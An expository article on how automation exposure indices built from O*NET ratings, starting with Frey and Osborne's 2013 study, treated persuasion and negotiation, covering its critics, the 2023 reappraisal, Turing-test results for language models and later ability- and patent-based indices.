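# Persuasion and negotiation in automation exposure indices, and what their record means for forecasting AI capabilities

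## What O*NET records and what an exposure index measures

An automation exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work a technology can do or speed up. Economists build most of these indices from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's free database of occupations. The best-known index comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which argued that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving but not persuasion, and counted negotiation among the skills that protect a job. Large language models now rival many people at persuasion and bargaining in experiments. These models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The data in O*NET help explain why a careful study expected persuasion to resist automation, and they strongly affect whether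 such scores can give warning of what AI will do next.

### What is in the database

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Labor Department last revised in 1991. The current release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, or about twenty tasks for each occupation with full data. Its main users are career advisers, job seekers, training agencies and employers, according to O*NET (2024), a filing with the White House budget office. O*NET was not designed to measure automation, as Frey and Osborne acknowledged. Earlier attempts to use the same data to rank jobs by how easily they could move abroad had produced doubtful results, with lawyers and judges near the top and data entry clerks near the bottom.

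Most indices draw on one or more of four kinds of O*NET entry: tasks, work activities, skills and abilities. A task belongs to a single occupation. Planning course content, for example, is a task of language teachers. A work activity, such as "advise others on health and safety issues", is more general and can cover tasks in many occupations. O*NET links each task to such activities, so an index can apply a rating given to an activity to every job that includes it. Skills and abilities describe the worker. In the framework that O*NET used until 2026, an ability was an enduring attribute of a person, such as memorization or manual dexterity, while a skill was a capacity developed through training or experience.

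The distinction between skills and abilities is smaller than it sounds, since "oral expression" is an ability and "speaking" is a skill. But persuasion and negotiation are among the 35 skills and not the 52 abilities, so an economist who builds an index from the abilities never has to judge how good machines are at either. Parts of the same work appear elsewhere in O*NET, for instance in the knowledge list, which includes sales techniques and labour negotiation. In May 2026, O*NET split the skills into "essential" and "transferable" and put persuasion and negotiation in the transferable group, but most of the published indices in question predate that change.

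Workers rate the tasks and work activities of their jobs because they know the daily routine best. Skills are different: eight trained analysts rate them for each occupation, using written information about it, according to *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2024). Analysts probably understand abstract terms like "negotiation" better than most jobholders do, and some jobholders may overstate their own skills in the hope of better pay.

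The analysts agree closely with one another. In the 2024 round, their level ratings had a median reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect consistency. Some of that agreement arises because analysts who return to an occupation can see the previous average. The analysts are also rating how much persuasion a job demands of a person, not what a machine could do.

### Importance, level and the social skills

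O*NET OnLine's *Persuasion*, an entry on the database's public website, defines the skill as "persuading others to change their minds or behavior". O*NET OnLine's *Negotiation* defines negotiation as "bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences". Social perceptiveness, the third social skill that will come up often, means being aware of how other people react and understanding why.

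Read literally, O*NET's definition of negotiation describes a mediator, but most of the accompanying examples do not. In two of them, contracting with a wholesaler to sell goods at a given cost and negotiating a treaty as an ambassador, the negotiator represents one side. Most AI experiments also test bargaining for one side, so their results fit the examples better than the definition.

Each skill gets two ratings per occupation. Importance runs from 1 to 5 and records how much the skill matters to the job. Level runs from 0 to 7 and records how advanced the skill has to be. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important for lawyers and paralegals alike, though lawyers need a higher level of it (70 against 54, once both are on a common scale of 0 to 100). The conversion to that scale subtracts the lowest possible rating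 and divides by the range:

S = 100 × (O − L) / (H − L)

where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest ratings possible. A level of 5 out of 7 becomes 71.

The level scale gets its meaning from examples, or anchors, at fixed points. For persuasion, soliciting donations for a charity sits at 28, convincing a supervisor to buy new office equipment at 57, and changing a jury's opinion in a complex legal case at 85. The National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.3* (2026) includes sample ratings for farm equipment mechanics. The eight analysts gave them an average persuasion level of 2.25, which converts to 32, a little above the charity anchor. The mechanics' negotiation level of 1.5 converts to 21, below the lowest negotiation anchor, which is justifying a changed work schedule to a manager.

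Even mechanics, then, need some persuasion. In the ten rating rounds that Burgoyne and Reeder tabulate, covering 989 occupation ratings, no occupation had six or more of the eight analysts give persuasion the lowest importance rating, and the same is true of negotiation. By contrast, at least six analysts gave installing equipment the lowest rating for 86 of the 101 occupations in the latest round. An index that treats persuasion as a barrier to automation therefore cannot separate jobs that need it from jobs that don't. It has to rely on how much persuasion each job needs, which usually means the level rating.

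Frey and Osborne chose the level rating because they read its anchors as indicating what a machine would have to be capable of. For manual dexterity, their example, the anchors run from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges quickly, to open-heart surgery. Their reading assumes that these tasks have the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, but the anchors rank them by how much skill a person needs, and the order for machines may differ. A language model can produce a closing speech to a jury about as easily as a charity appeal, though this doesn't show how well either would persuade its audience. A high level rating is therefore decent evidence that few people can do something well, but much weaker evidence about what machines can do.

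### From ratings to a score

To get from entries like these to a single number, the builder of an index marks each piece of a job as exposed or not, weights the pieces and adds them up. Take an invented letting agent with five tasks, where 1 means that a language model can do the task and 0 means that it cannot:

| Task | Share of the job | Marks if persuasion and negotiation are out of reach | Marks if a model can do both |
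|---|---|---|---|
| Draft leases | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer written enquiries | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Show flats in person | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade hesitant applicants to sign | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Negotiate rent and repairs | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| **Exposure score** | | **0.45** | **0.80** |

Multiplying each mark by its share and adding the results gives 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 in one column and 0.80 in the other. The job is the same in both columns. The letting agent's score rises from the middle of the range to near the top because of a single judgement about what machines can do with people.

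Real indices are more elaborate, and they differ in nearly every part of this recipe. The weights can come from O*NET's importance ratings or from its division of tasks into core and supplemental ones. A core task is one that at least 67 percent of workers call relevant and whose importance rating averages at least 3. The marks have come from hired raters, from the overlap between task descriptions and patents, and from language models (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*). Some indices don't use tasks. Frey and Osborne fed nine O*NET variables, including persuasion and negotiation, into a statistical model that returned a probability for each occupation. Two indices can therefore give letting agents different scores without contradicting each other on any fact, because each defines "exposure" differently.

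### Four questions that often run together

Much of the confusion over these scores comes from reading an answer to one question as an answer to another.

In principle, a test can settle whether a machine can do the task. A model could write to half of the hesitant applicants and a human agent to the other half, and researchers could then count how many in each group sign. Frey and Osborne took up this question. They set out to judge occupations "from a technological capabilities point of view", by asking which engineering problems stood in the way of automation.

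An exposure index that measures whether a model saves a worker time can count a task as exposed even if no machine could do it alone. For example, a model that cannot close a deal may still cut an hour from preparing for one. A model can also do a whole task without saving time, if somebody has to check every line of the result.

Whether firms adopt AI depends on price, law, habit and customers' patience, and the best evidence of adoption is actual use. Handa and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, matched conversations with its Claude models from December 2024 and January 2025 to O*NET tasks. About 36 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only about 4 percent in three quarters or more. A task needed only fifteen conversations from five accounts to count. The data came from one company's chatbot, and use has grown a great deal since.

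The same study looked at which of the 35 skills Claude displayed in its replies, and negotiation hardly appeared. That may only mean that few people brought their negotiations to a chatbot that winter, so Handa and colleagues seem too quick to take the pattern as showing where people complement AI. High counts are no more reliable as evidence of ability. Active listening ranked second of all the skills, probably because, as they note, Claude habitually rephrases what users write and asks them clarifying questions. These counts measure how often a skill appears in use, not how good the model is at it.

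An occupation may score 0.80 on an exposure index and still grow. The economist David Autor argued in 2015 that automating some tasks often makes the people who do the remaining ones more valuable, and so raises the demand for them. Technology can also create new tasks. Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, but this caveat was easy to overlook beside their estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation.

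The record of persuasion and negotiation bears mainly on whether a machine can do the task. The number of letting agents still at work in 2026, even if it had halved, would not by itself show whether persuasion was correctly rated as hard to automate.

### Capability, danger and the meanings of "rated safe"

AI researchers use "capability" to mean what a system can do when tested under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Testing matters more for language models than for earlier machines such as industrial robots, which engineers built for a known job. Developers don't write a separate program for each of a language model's skills. The same model can draft a lease and argue with a tenant, so they may learn how well it persuades only when they or others measure it.

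A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm, either through misuse or through the AI system's own conduct. Persuasion is an obvious candidate, since the skill used to let flats could also be used to talk people out of their savings or sway them with falsehoods. An exposure score does not measure this potential for harm. It weights tasks by their place in paid work, so a skill that takes up 2 percent of every job counts for 2 percent however much damage it could do. The economic barriers to adoption offer little protection, because a fraudster does not need an employer's approval to use a chatbot.

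People who say an index "rated persuasion safe" from automation may mean any of three things, and the letting agent's score shows how they differ.

The builders may have considered persuasion and negotiation, judged them too hard for machines, and entered zeros, which gives 0.45. That judgment is a claim about technology that experiments can disprove.

They may have *left both skills off the list*. The two tasks then drop out, and the score is based only on the other three, which gives 0.45 out of 0.65, or 0.69. This is higher than before, but it includes no judgement about persuasion or negotiation, so it would stay the same however good a model became at negotiating.

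The *scoring instructions may instead have ruled persuasion out*. Suppose raters are told to mark any task that depends on dealing with another person as unexposed. The score is again 0.45, the same as for builders who thought persuasion was hard, but a rater who believed a model could do the persuading would still have to enter zero. Evidence that machines persuade well would not contradict that rating, though it would be a reason to change the instructions.

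## How Frey and Osborne's 2013 study turned social skills into barriers to automation

A decade before Frey and Osborne scored any occupation, economists had put persuasion among the things computers could not do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly. They split the rest into non-routine manual work, such as truck driving, and non-routine "analytic and interactive" work, which included persuading, selling, medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others.

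### From tacit knowledge to bottlenecks

Autor and colleagues attributed the difficulty of computerizing persuasion to tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". When they wrote, a programmer had to spell out what the computer should do in every contingency, and nobody could write down the rules by which a good salesperson persuades a reluctant customer. They observed that very few computer technologies could "form persuasive arguments". But they said only that such tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerization, and in a footnote they mentioned neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part.

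Their economic model shows why it matters which group a task falls into. Output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers add directly to routine labour, so as they get cheaper they replace it. Non-routine labour stands outside the bracket, and an extra hour of it produces more as C grows. With β at one half, for instance, quadrupling the bracket doubles the value of that extra hour. For persuading and selling they therefore predicted "strong complementarities", meaning that cheaper computers would make persuaders more valuable.

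The job figures up to 2012 fitted this well. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while mathematics-heavy but less social jobs shrank by 3.3 points. Deming's explanation was again tacit knowledge. Reading other people's minds and reacting to them "is an unconscious process" that humans have had thousands of years to evolve, he wrote in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes. The figures are good evidence that the computers of those decades did not replace people in social jobs, but weaker evidence about later machines, because most computers in that period ran on rules that programmers had written.

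Frey and Osborne saw that machine learning had weakened the argument from tacit knowledge. The 2003 paper had given driving through city traffic and reading handwriting as examples of non-routine tasks, and ten years later machines could do much of both. They had learned patterns from data, without anyone having managed to state the rules. Frey and Osborne concluded that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task that did not run into an engineering "bottleneck". They named three: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. In the equation above, N now stood only for labour of these kinds. Social intelligence included persuasion, negotiation and care.

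The exception for social tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of Frey and Osborne's case. They argued that chat programs performed badly largely because people have a great deal of "common sense" information that is difficult to articulate and that someone would have to supply to the algorithm. This is Polanyi's argument, which they had just set aside for driving. If a car could learn from records of driving, a program might learn how people persuade each other from records of conversation, and the internet already held plenty of those. They suggested something similar about humour, saying that a computer could make a subtle joke if it had a database as rich as human knowledge and some way of measuring how subtle its jokes were. They did not extend the idea to persuasion.

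### Seventy labels, nine ratings and 702 probabilities

The automation Frey and Osborne wanted to predict had not happened yet, so they started from expert judgement. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford University's Engineering Sciences Department, they and a group of machine learning researchers looked over O*NET's job description and task list for each of 70 occupations and labelled the occupations by hand. They asked whether the job's tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them.

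The group labelled an occupation 1 if machines could do every task in it, if necessary after some simplification, and 0 if there was at least one task they could not do. It labelled only the occupations it felt most confident about, giving a 1 to 37 of them, including cashiers, loan officers, paralegals, accountants and taxi drivers, and a 0 to the other 33, including chief executives, lawyers, clergy, judges, marriage therapists and waiters. A 0 does not show which tasks machines could not do, or how many. The group labelled whole jobs and did not label persuasion or negotiation separately.

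The two skills entered at the next step, when Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

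Eight of the nine O*NET characteristics are level ratings, and the ninth, for cramped work space, records how often the job involves it. Coelli and Borland (2019) write in *Behind the headline number* that O*NET offered 246 such characteristics, and they found no detailed justification for choosing these nine.

A statistical model then looked for a pattern linking the nine ratings to the 70 labels and applied it to all 702 occupations for which there were data. The model gives each job a hidden "automatability" value, f, and turns it into a probability with the logistic formula:

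P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 3 gives 0.95 and an f of −3 gives 0.05. Frey and Osborne estimated f with a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that jobs with similar ratings have similar values of f, whereas a simpler model would add up the ratings using fixed weights. Each labelled job shifts the estimates for other jobs towards its own label, and the shift is smaller for jobs with less similar ratings. For a job that resembles none of the labelled ones, f stays near 0 and the probability stays near 0.5.

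A toy example shows what this means for an occupation that nobody labelled. Suppose that there are only two ratings, persuasion and negotiation, and two labelled jobs. Job A has ratings of 60 and 55 and a label of 0. Job B has ratings of 30 and 25 and a label of 1. The unlabelled job C has ratings of 33 and 29. By Pythagoras, C is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points away from B and √(27² + 26²) = 37.5 points away from A. The classifier converts each distance d into a similarity, for which the usual formula is

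similarity = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly the pull fades. With ℓ at 20, C's similarity to B is 0.97 and its similarity to A is 0.17. If each labelled job pulls with a strength of 3, upwards for a 1 and downwards for a 0, then f = 3 × 0.97 − 3 × 0.17 = 2.4, and C's probability of automation is 0.92. (The real classifier works out the strength of all 70 pulls together, across nine ratings.)

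Job C scores 0.92 because it resembles job B, which the experts gave a 1. Nobody assessed whether a machine could do job C itself. If the experts had given B a 0, the same ratings would have produced an f of −3.4 and a score of 0.03 for C. The published probabilities for 632 of the 702 occupations come only from comparisons of this kind.

The classifier also rescored the labelled jobs, sometimes by a lot. Waiters went from a label of 0 to a score of 0.94, and surveyors went from 1 to 0.38. Frey and Osborne counted this as a strength because the algorithm could correct mistaken labels. But the group had labelled only the jobs it was surest of, and similarity across nine ratings doesn't seem like a good reason to overrule people who had read what waiters do.

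### Persuaders at both ends of the ranking

Frey and Osborne called a probability of automation below 0.3 low risk and one above 0.7 high risk. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average persuasion rating was 48 in low-risk jobs, 35 in medium-risk jobs and 32 in high-risk jobs. For negotiation, the averages were 44, 33 and 30. These gaps are not enormous. On O*NET's persuasion scale, the average low-risk job and the average high-risk job both fall between the charity appeal and the request for office equipment, which are both fairly modest tasks.

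Individual scores vary far more, even among people who persuade or bargain for a living:

| Occupation | Experts' label | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Sales engineers | none | 0.004 |
| Chief executives | 0 | 0.015 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | none | 0.06 |
| Public relations specialists | none | 0.18 |
| Advertising sales agents | none | 0.54 |
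| Real estate sales agents | none | 0.86 |
| Insurance sales agents | none | 0.92 |
| Loan officers | 1 | 0.98 |
| Telemarketers | none | 0.99 |

Telemarketers rank as the most exposed of all 702 occupations, although their work consists largely of persuading strangers. Frey and Osborne admitted that the high scores for some sales jobs looked counterintuitive. They explained that cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers deal with people but "do not necessarily require a high degree of social intelligence". This explanation may well be right. They expected jobs that demand a high level of social skill to be safe, but their method rated a good deal of everyday selling as exposed, so it is too simple to say that they thought persuasion was safe.

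The method may not have distinguished well between kinds of selling. In the official sales group, the experts labelled only cashiers, which they gave a 1. The scores for the other sales occupations, from 0.004 for sales engineers to 0.99 for telemarketers, come almost entirely from comparisons with jobs outside sales.

The averages also don't show that persuasion and negotiation themselves protected jobs, because low-risk jobs had high ratings for originality and social perceptiveness too. A chief executive, for example, needs all four. Coelli and Borland tried to separate the effects of these skills by fitting an ordinary logistic regression, with one weight per rating, to the 70 labels. A negative weight means that a higher rating makes a label of 1 less likely, as expected if the skill is a barrier.

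Social perceptiveness had a strongly negative weight (−7.9, standard error 2.7). Persuasion's weight was also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero (−2.5, standard error 1.9). Negotiation had a positive weight (4.6, standard error 2.2), so among jobs alike in the other eight ratings, those that needed more negotiation were more likely to have a 1.

The exercise shows that the labels contain very little separate information about persuasion or negotiation. It does not show that negotiation makes a job easier to automate, because the ratings overlap heavily, 70 jobs are too few to separate the effects of nine ratings, and Frey and Osborne's own classifier did not use fixed weights. The case for treating these two skills as barriers rests on the argument that Frey and Osborne made before they calculated anything.

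### The evidence from Turing tests

Frey and Osborne wrote that it was still hard to get computers to recognise natural human emotion in real time, and harder still to get them to respond to it intelligently. Computers could not even hold a convincing conversation in plain text. As evidence, they cited the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, had tested chat programs this way since 1990, and the programs had so far failed to convince the judges that they were human.

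Frey and Osborne cited no experiment in which a machine tried to persuade someone or negotiate. They reasoned that machines fail to pass as human, so they lack social intelligence, and therefore can't persuade or negotiate. The last inference is the weakest. A charity's appeal letter can raise money without readers thinking a friend wrote it. Similarly, a program could negotiate well even if people knew it was a program, and one that passed as human could still be bad at selling.

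The evidence is now out of date. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests with language models, always including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of the prompts they tried, passed in 49.7 percent of games, against 66 percent for real people and 22 percent for ELIZA. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. They took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent of the time.

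In the format closest to the Loebner contests, a judge talks to a person and a machine at once. This is harder for the machine because the judge can compare the two directly. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this format in 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. They told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had these instructions, judges picked it as the human in 73 percent of games, far more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, in 56 percent of games, and ELIZA in 23 percent.

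The games were short, with a median of eight messages, and the judges were not experts. Judges who said something bizarre or tried a standard trick, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, guessed right more often than those who made small talk. The persona also made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Anyone who tested GPT-4.5 only with the plain prompt would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability to pass as human.

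Twelve years after Frey and Osborne's paper, machines could pass the Turing test. Their earlier failure to do so had been the main evidence for the social barrier. Neither result establishes whether machines can persuade people in general, because the test measures persuasion on a single point. Each witness tries to convince the judge that it is human, and the machine has to do so even though the claim is false.

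### What the accuracy score measures

The 702 probabilities seem scientific mostly because of one score, 0.894. Frey and Osborne calculated it by training the classifier on a random half of the labelled jobs, having it predict the labels of the other half, and repeating this a hundred times. The score is the area under a standard accuracy curve, which equals the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen job labelled 1 above a randomly chosen job labelled 0. The classifier therefore ordered about nine in ten such pairs correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

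"Correctly" here means in agreement with the experts. Frey and Osborne understood this, and wrote that the result verified that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related to the O∗NET variables". They used a separate symbol for whether a job is *truly* automatable, and noted that nobody could observe this until somebody had automated the job. Handel, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, makes the same point as a criticism in his slides *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, where he says that the algorithm predicts hand-made labels that no outside evidence validates.

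The agreement is also less impressive than it looks because Frey and Osborne chose the nine ratings and labelled the jobs with the same beliefs in mind. They thought that social, creative and manual skill held machines back, so a high score shows that their labels were consistent with their choice of ratings. Repeating the test on a hundred random halves of the labelled jobs shows that the result didn't depend on any single label, but if the whole group underestimated what machines would do with language, every half contained that mistake. The labelled jobs were also the ones the group found easiest to judge, so the classifier may do worse on the other 632.

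The ratings describe what jobs demand of people, so they could not correct a mistake about language. The classifier associated high persuasion ratings with difficulty for machines only because jobs with those ratings tended to have labels of 0.

The labelling question was about the state-of-the-art equipment of 2013, but Frey and Osborne also made predictions about later years. They wrote that computers were unlikely to replace workers in jobs requiring complex social intelligence "over the next decade or two", and that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, in which a first wave of automation would take jobs in transport, offices and factories. A "technological plateau" would follow, and a second wave would come only after engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks.

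In their section on limitations, however, Frey and Osborne declined to predict how many years it would take to overcome any bottleneck, because such predictions are notoriously difficult. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the social bottleneck will probably outlast the next decade or two, which is itself a prediction about timing. Their method provides no basis for one, since neither the labels nor the ratings measure how fast machines were improving at conversation. Coelli and Borland also doubted the plateau. They thought the clustering of probabilities near 0 and 1 was much more likely to be a by-product of a logistic model and a nearly even split of labels than a sign of two waves.

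### Critics who thought the scores too high

Most of the criticism was about the estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk, which most critics thought far too high. The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that people with the same job title do different mixes of tasks, so a machine that could replace one of them might not replace another. They used survey data on individual workers' tasks to estimate how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. By this method, only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk.

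Coelli and Borland, who summarise this work, doubt that variation within occupations explains the difference. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the contrasts between occupations and leaves fewer workers with extreme scores. Whichever view is right, the 9 percent figure is weak evidence about persuasion, because Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which already reflect the judgement that social skills protect a job.

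Coelli and Borland's own criticism is more fundamental because it concerns the labels. Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions, and some of the labels are odd. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1, although O*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to management. By making the labels "conditional on the availability of big data", Frey and Osborne also assumed away the work of gathering information, which is a large part of many skilled jobs.

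Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. On their own, the probabilities had some predictive power. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0. Once they controlled for whether the work was routine or non-routine, manual or cognitive, the difference fell to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Those categories, which date from 2003, predicted employment growth about as well without the probabilities. Handel similarly found that the Bureau's ordinary employment projections predicted changes in the size of the three risk groups over eight years better than Frey and Osborne did.

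Frey and Osborne can fairly respond to the employment evidence by saying that they set out to assess what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Five years is also a short time to judge a forecast for a decade or two. The complaints about labelling are harder to answer.

These critics paid little attention to the occupations labelled zero, and hardly considered that the experts might have been too pessimistic about machines, particularly about conversation. Handel complained that the labelling group had no devil's advocate to counter its optimism about AI, but one could have been just as useful against pessimism. Coelli and Borland recommended going back to the categories of Autor and colleagues, which also treat persuading and selling as non-routine. They doubted the label for accountants partly because AI was thought to be unable to interpret information.

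### The 2023 reappraisal

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, written in 2023 after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They recalled basing their earlier reasoning on Turing tests and the weak chatbots of the time, one of which had fooled a third of its judges by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English. Because progress had been limited "even in basic text communication", they had concluded that jobs needing human-level social intelligence were safe.

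Frey and Osborne later gave up much of their conclusion that social skills were a barrier to automation. AI could pick out the phrases that made negotiators, estate agents and insurance brokers more persuasive, and Walmart was already using it to negotiate prices with some suppliers. As a general rule, if people could do a task remotely, AI could potentially do it too. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear.

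But Frey and Osborne thought that the social barrier had moved rather than gone, and the best version of their argument holds even if machines are good at persuasion. Suppose that AI writes excellent love letters for everybody. Readers can then learn nothing about the sender from a good letter, so much more depends on the first date. Similarly, if fluent, persuasive text becomes easy to produce, it could become *more* valuable to be convincing in person, where language models cannot compete because they have no bodies.

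The other half of the argument is about trust between people who know each other. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and Frey and Osborne thought that trust built through personal relationships probably helps. When the pandemic forced venture capitalists to work remotely, they relied on their existing networks and on partners they had invested with before. Amazon used AI to press suppliers for better terms on small contracts but kept human account managers for brands such as Nestlé and Procter & Gamble. A chatbot that invents a fact can do a company far more harm in a negotiation with its largest customer than in a minor one. Frey and Osborne's rule of thumb was that the more transactional a relationship is, the more easily a machine can take it over.

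The reappraisal gives a much better account of work that relies on social skills than the 2013 study does, because it distinguishes between kinds of persuasion that O*NET puts under one heading. The 2013 study treated the barrier as something machines could not do, while the reappraisal attributes it partly to that and partly to what customers want and what firms will risk. Those preferences can change without any advance in AI, or stay the same despite one. The studies of sales and debt collection that come later test some of this account in practice.

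The two papers are in tension over whether face-to-face contact protects a job from automation. In 2013, Frey and Osborne explained why automation would probably reach further than offshoring. Economists who study offshoring treat a need for face-to-face contact as something that keeps a job at home, but self-service tills had largely replaced cashiers, who deal with customers face to face. In the paper published ten years later, in-person contact was what protected a job. The two positions are compatible if contact protects a job mainly when it is part of a relationship, as with a family doctor, and less when it is part of a transaction, as with buying groceries.

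Frey and Osborne's forecast for the technology was less persuasive. They thought language models might not improve much further, because training data and computing power were running short. They expected the bottlenecks of 2013 to hold "for the foreseeable future" unless there were major breakthroughs. The later Turing tests suggest otherwise, at least for conversation by text. GPT-4.5 beat real people in the harder format within two years of GPT-4 doing worse than them in the easier one.

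If the reappraisal is right that the barrier now lies in persuading people face to face, the social ratings behind the 2013 scores cannot identify the jobs it protects. O*NET's persuasion rating does not distinguish between persuading someone in person and in writing. A letting agent who wins over applicants during viewings gets the same rating as one who does so entirely by message, although Frey and Osborne would now expect a machine to replace only the second.

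## How later indices treated persuasion and negotiation

Few later indices repeat Frey and Osborne's judgement that persuasion and negotiation are hard for machines. Later researchers scored abilities, patents or tasks instead of a hand-picked set of skills, so persuasion and negotiation were either left out of the calculation or included as parts of particular tasks. For those tasks, the scoring instructions often determined the score before anyone considered how well a machine could persuade or negotiate.

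### Matching AI applications to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted an index they had published two years earlier. It starts from ten AI applications, including strategy games, image recognition, translation and language modelling. A crowdsourced survey supplied a score for how closely each application relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. The exposure of ability j is

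A_j = Σ_i α_i x_ij

where x_ij is the relatedness of application i to ability j, and α_i is the weight on that application. The exposure of occupation k is then a weighted average over its abilities:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

where L and I are O*NET's ratings of how prevalent and how important the ability is in the job. In the original index every α was 1. For the 2023 version, Felten and his co-authors set α to 1 for language modelling and 0 for everything else.

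An invented example with three abilities shows how the formula works:

| Ability | Relatedness to language modelling | Telemarketer's weight (L × I) | Mechanic's weight (L × I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral expression | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Arm-hand steadiness | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The telemarketer scores (0.648 + 0.100 + 0.0005) / 0.93 = 0.80, and the mechanic scores (0.225 + 0.150 + 0.024) / 1.03 = 0.39. The sum includes only abilities, and persuasion is a skill, so it is left out. If O*NET's analysts raised the telemarketer's persuasion rating from 1 to 7, the score would still be 0.80.

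Telemarketers came first in Felten's 2023 language-model ranking, followed by a long run of university teachers. They had also topped Frey and Osborne's 2013 list, but that classifier placed them by their resemblance to other jobs, whereas Felten's formula probably put them first because their work consists almost entirely of talking and listening. Arbitrators and mediators moved much further, from an automation probability of only 0.06 in 2013 to 16th in the language-model ranking and 20th in Felten's original one.

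Neither result is evidence that a language model can close a sale or settle a dispute. Survey respondents rated how closely an application is related to an ability, and the formula doesn't measure how well the application performs, so a weak chatbot and an excellent one would produce the same scores. Felten and colleagues were careful about this for telemarketers, suggesting that a model might give prompts to a human caller or replace the caller with a bot.

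They also found that scores based on language modeling alone had a correlation of 0.979 with the original scores, which used ten applications, including video games and image recognition. This suggests the index mainly separates mental work from physical work and is not very sensitive to which kind of AI has advanced.

### Patents, a crowd's ratings and benchmarks

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) measured exposure by the overlap between the text of patents and job tasks, rather than by asking people for their opinions about machines. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb drew 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents. Under this method, a task such as negotiating a contract counts as exposed only if AI patents use similar words.

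Webb first tried the method on software and industrial robots, and found that the occupations it rated as highly exposed had lost jobs and pay. This is a better check than most indices have had. But engineers build an industrial robot for a known purpose and describe that purpose in the patent. An inventor patenting a better way to process text need not mention tenants or customers, even if the resulting system turns out to be good at persuading them.

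In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock introduced a rubric for judging how suitable each work activity is for machine learning. The ratings were crowdsourced, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures. O*NET's activities include negotiating purchases and contracts, so negotiation was among the activities rated. The resulting occupation scores vary little. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, give a range of 2.60 to 3.55 across 750 occupations, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Small differences in how the crowd judged dealings with people could therefore move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

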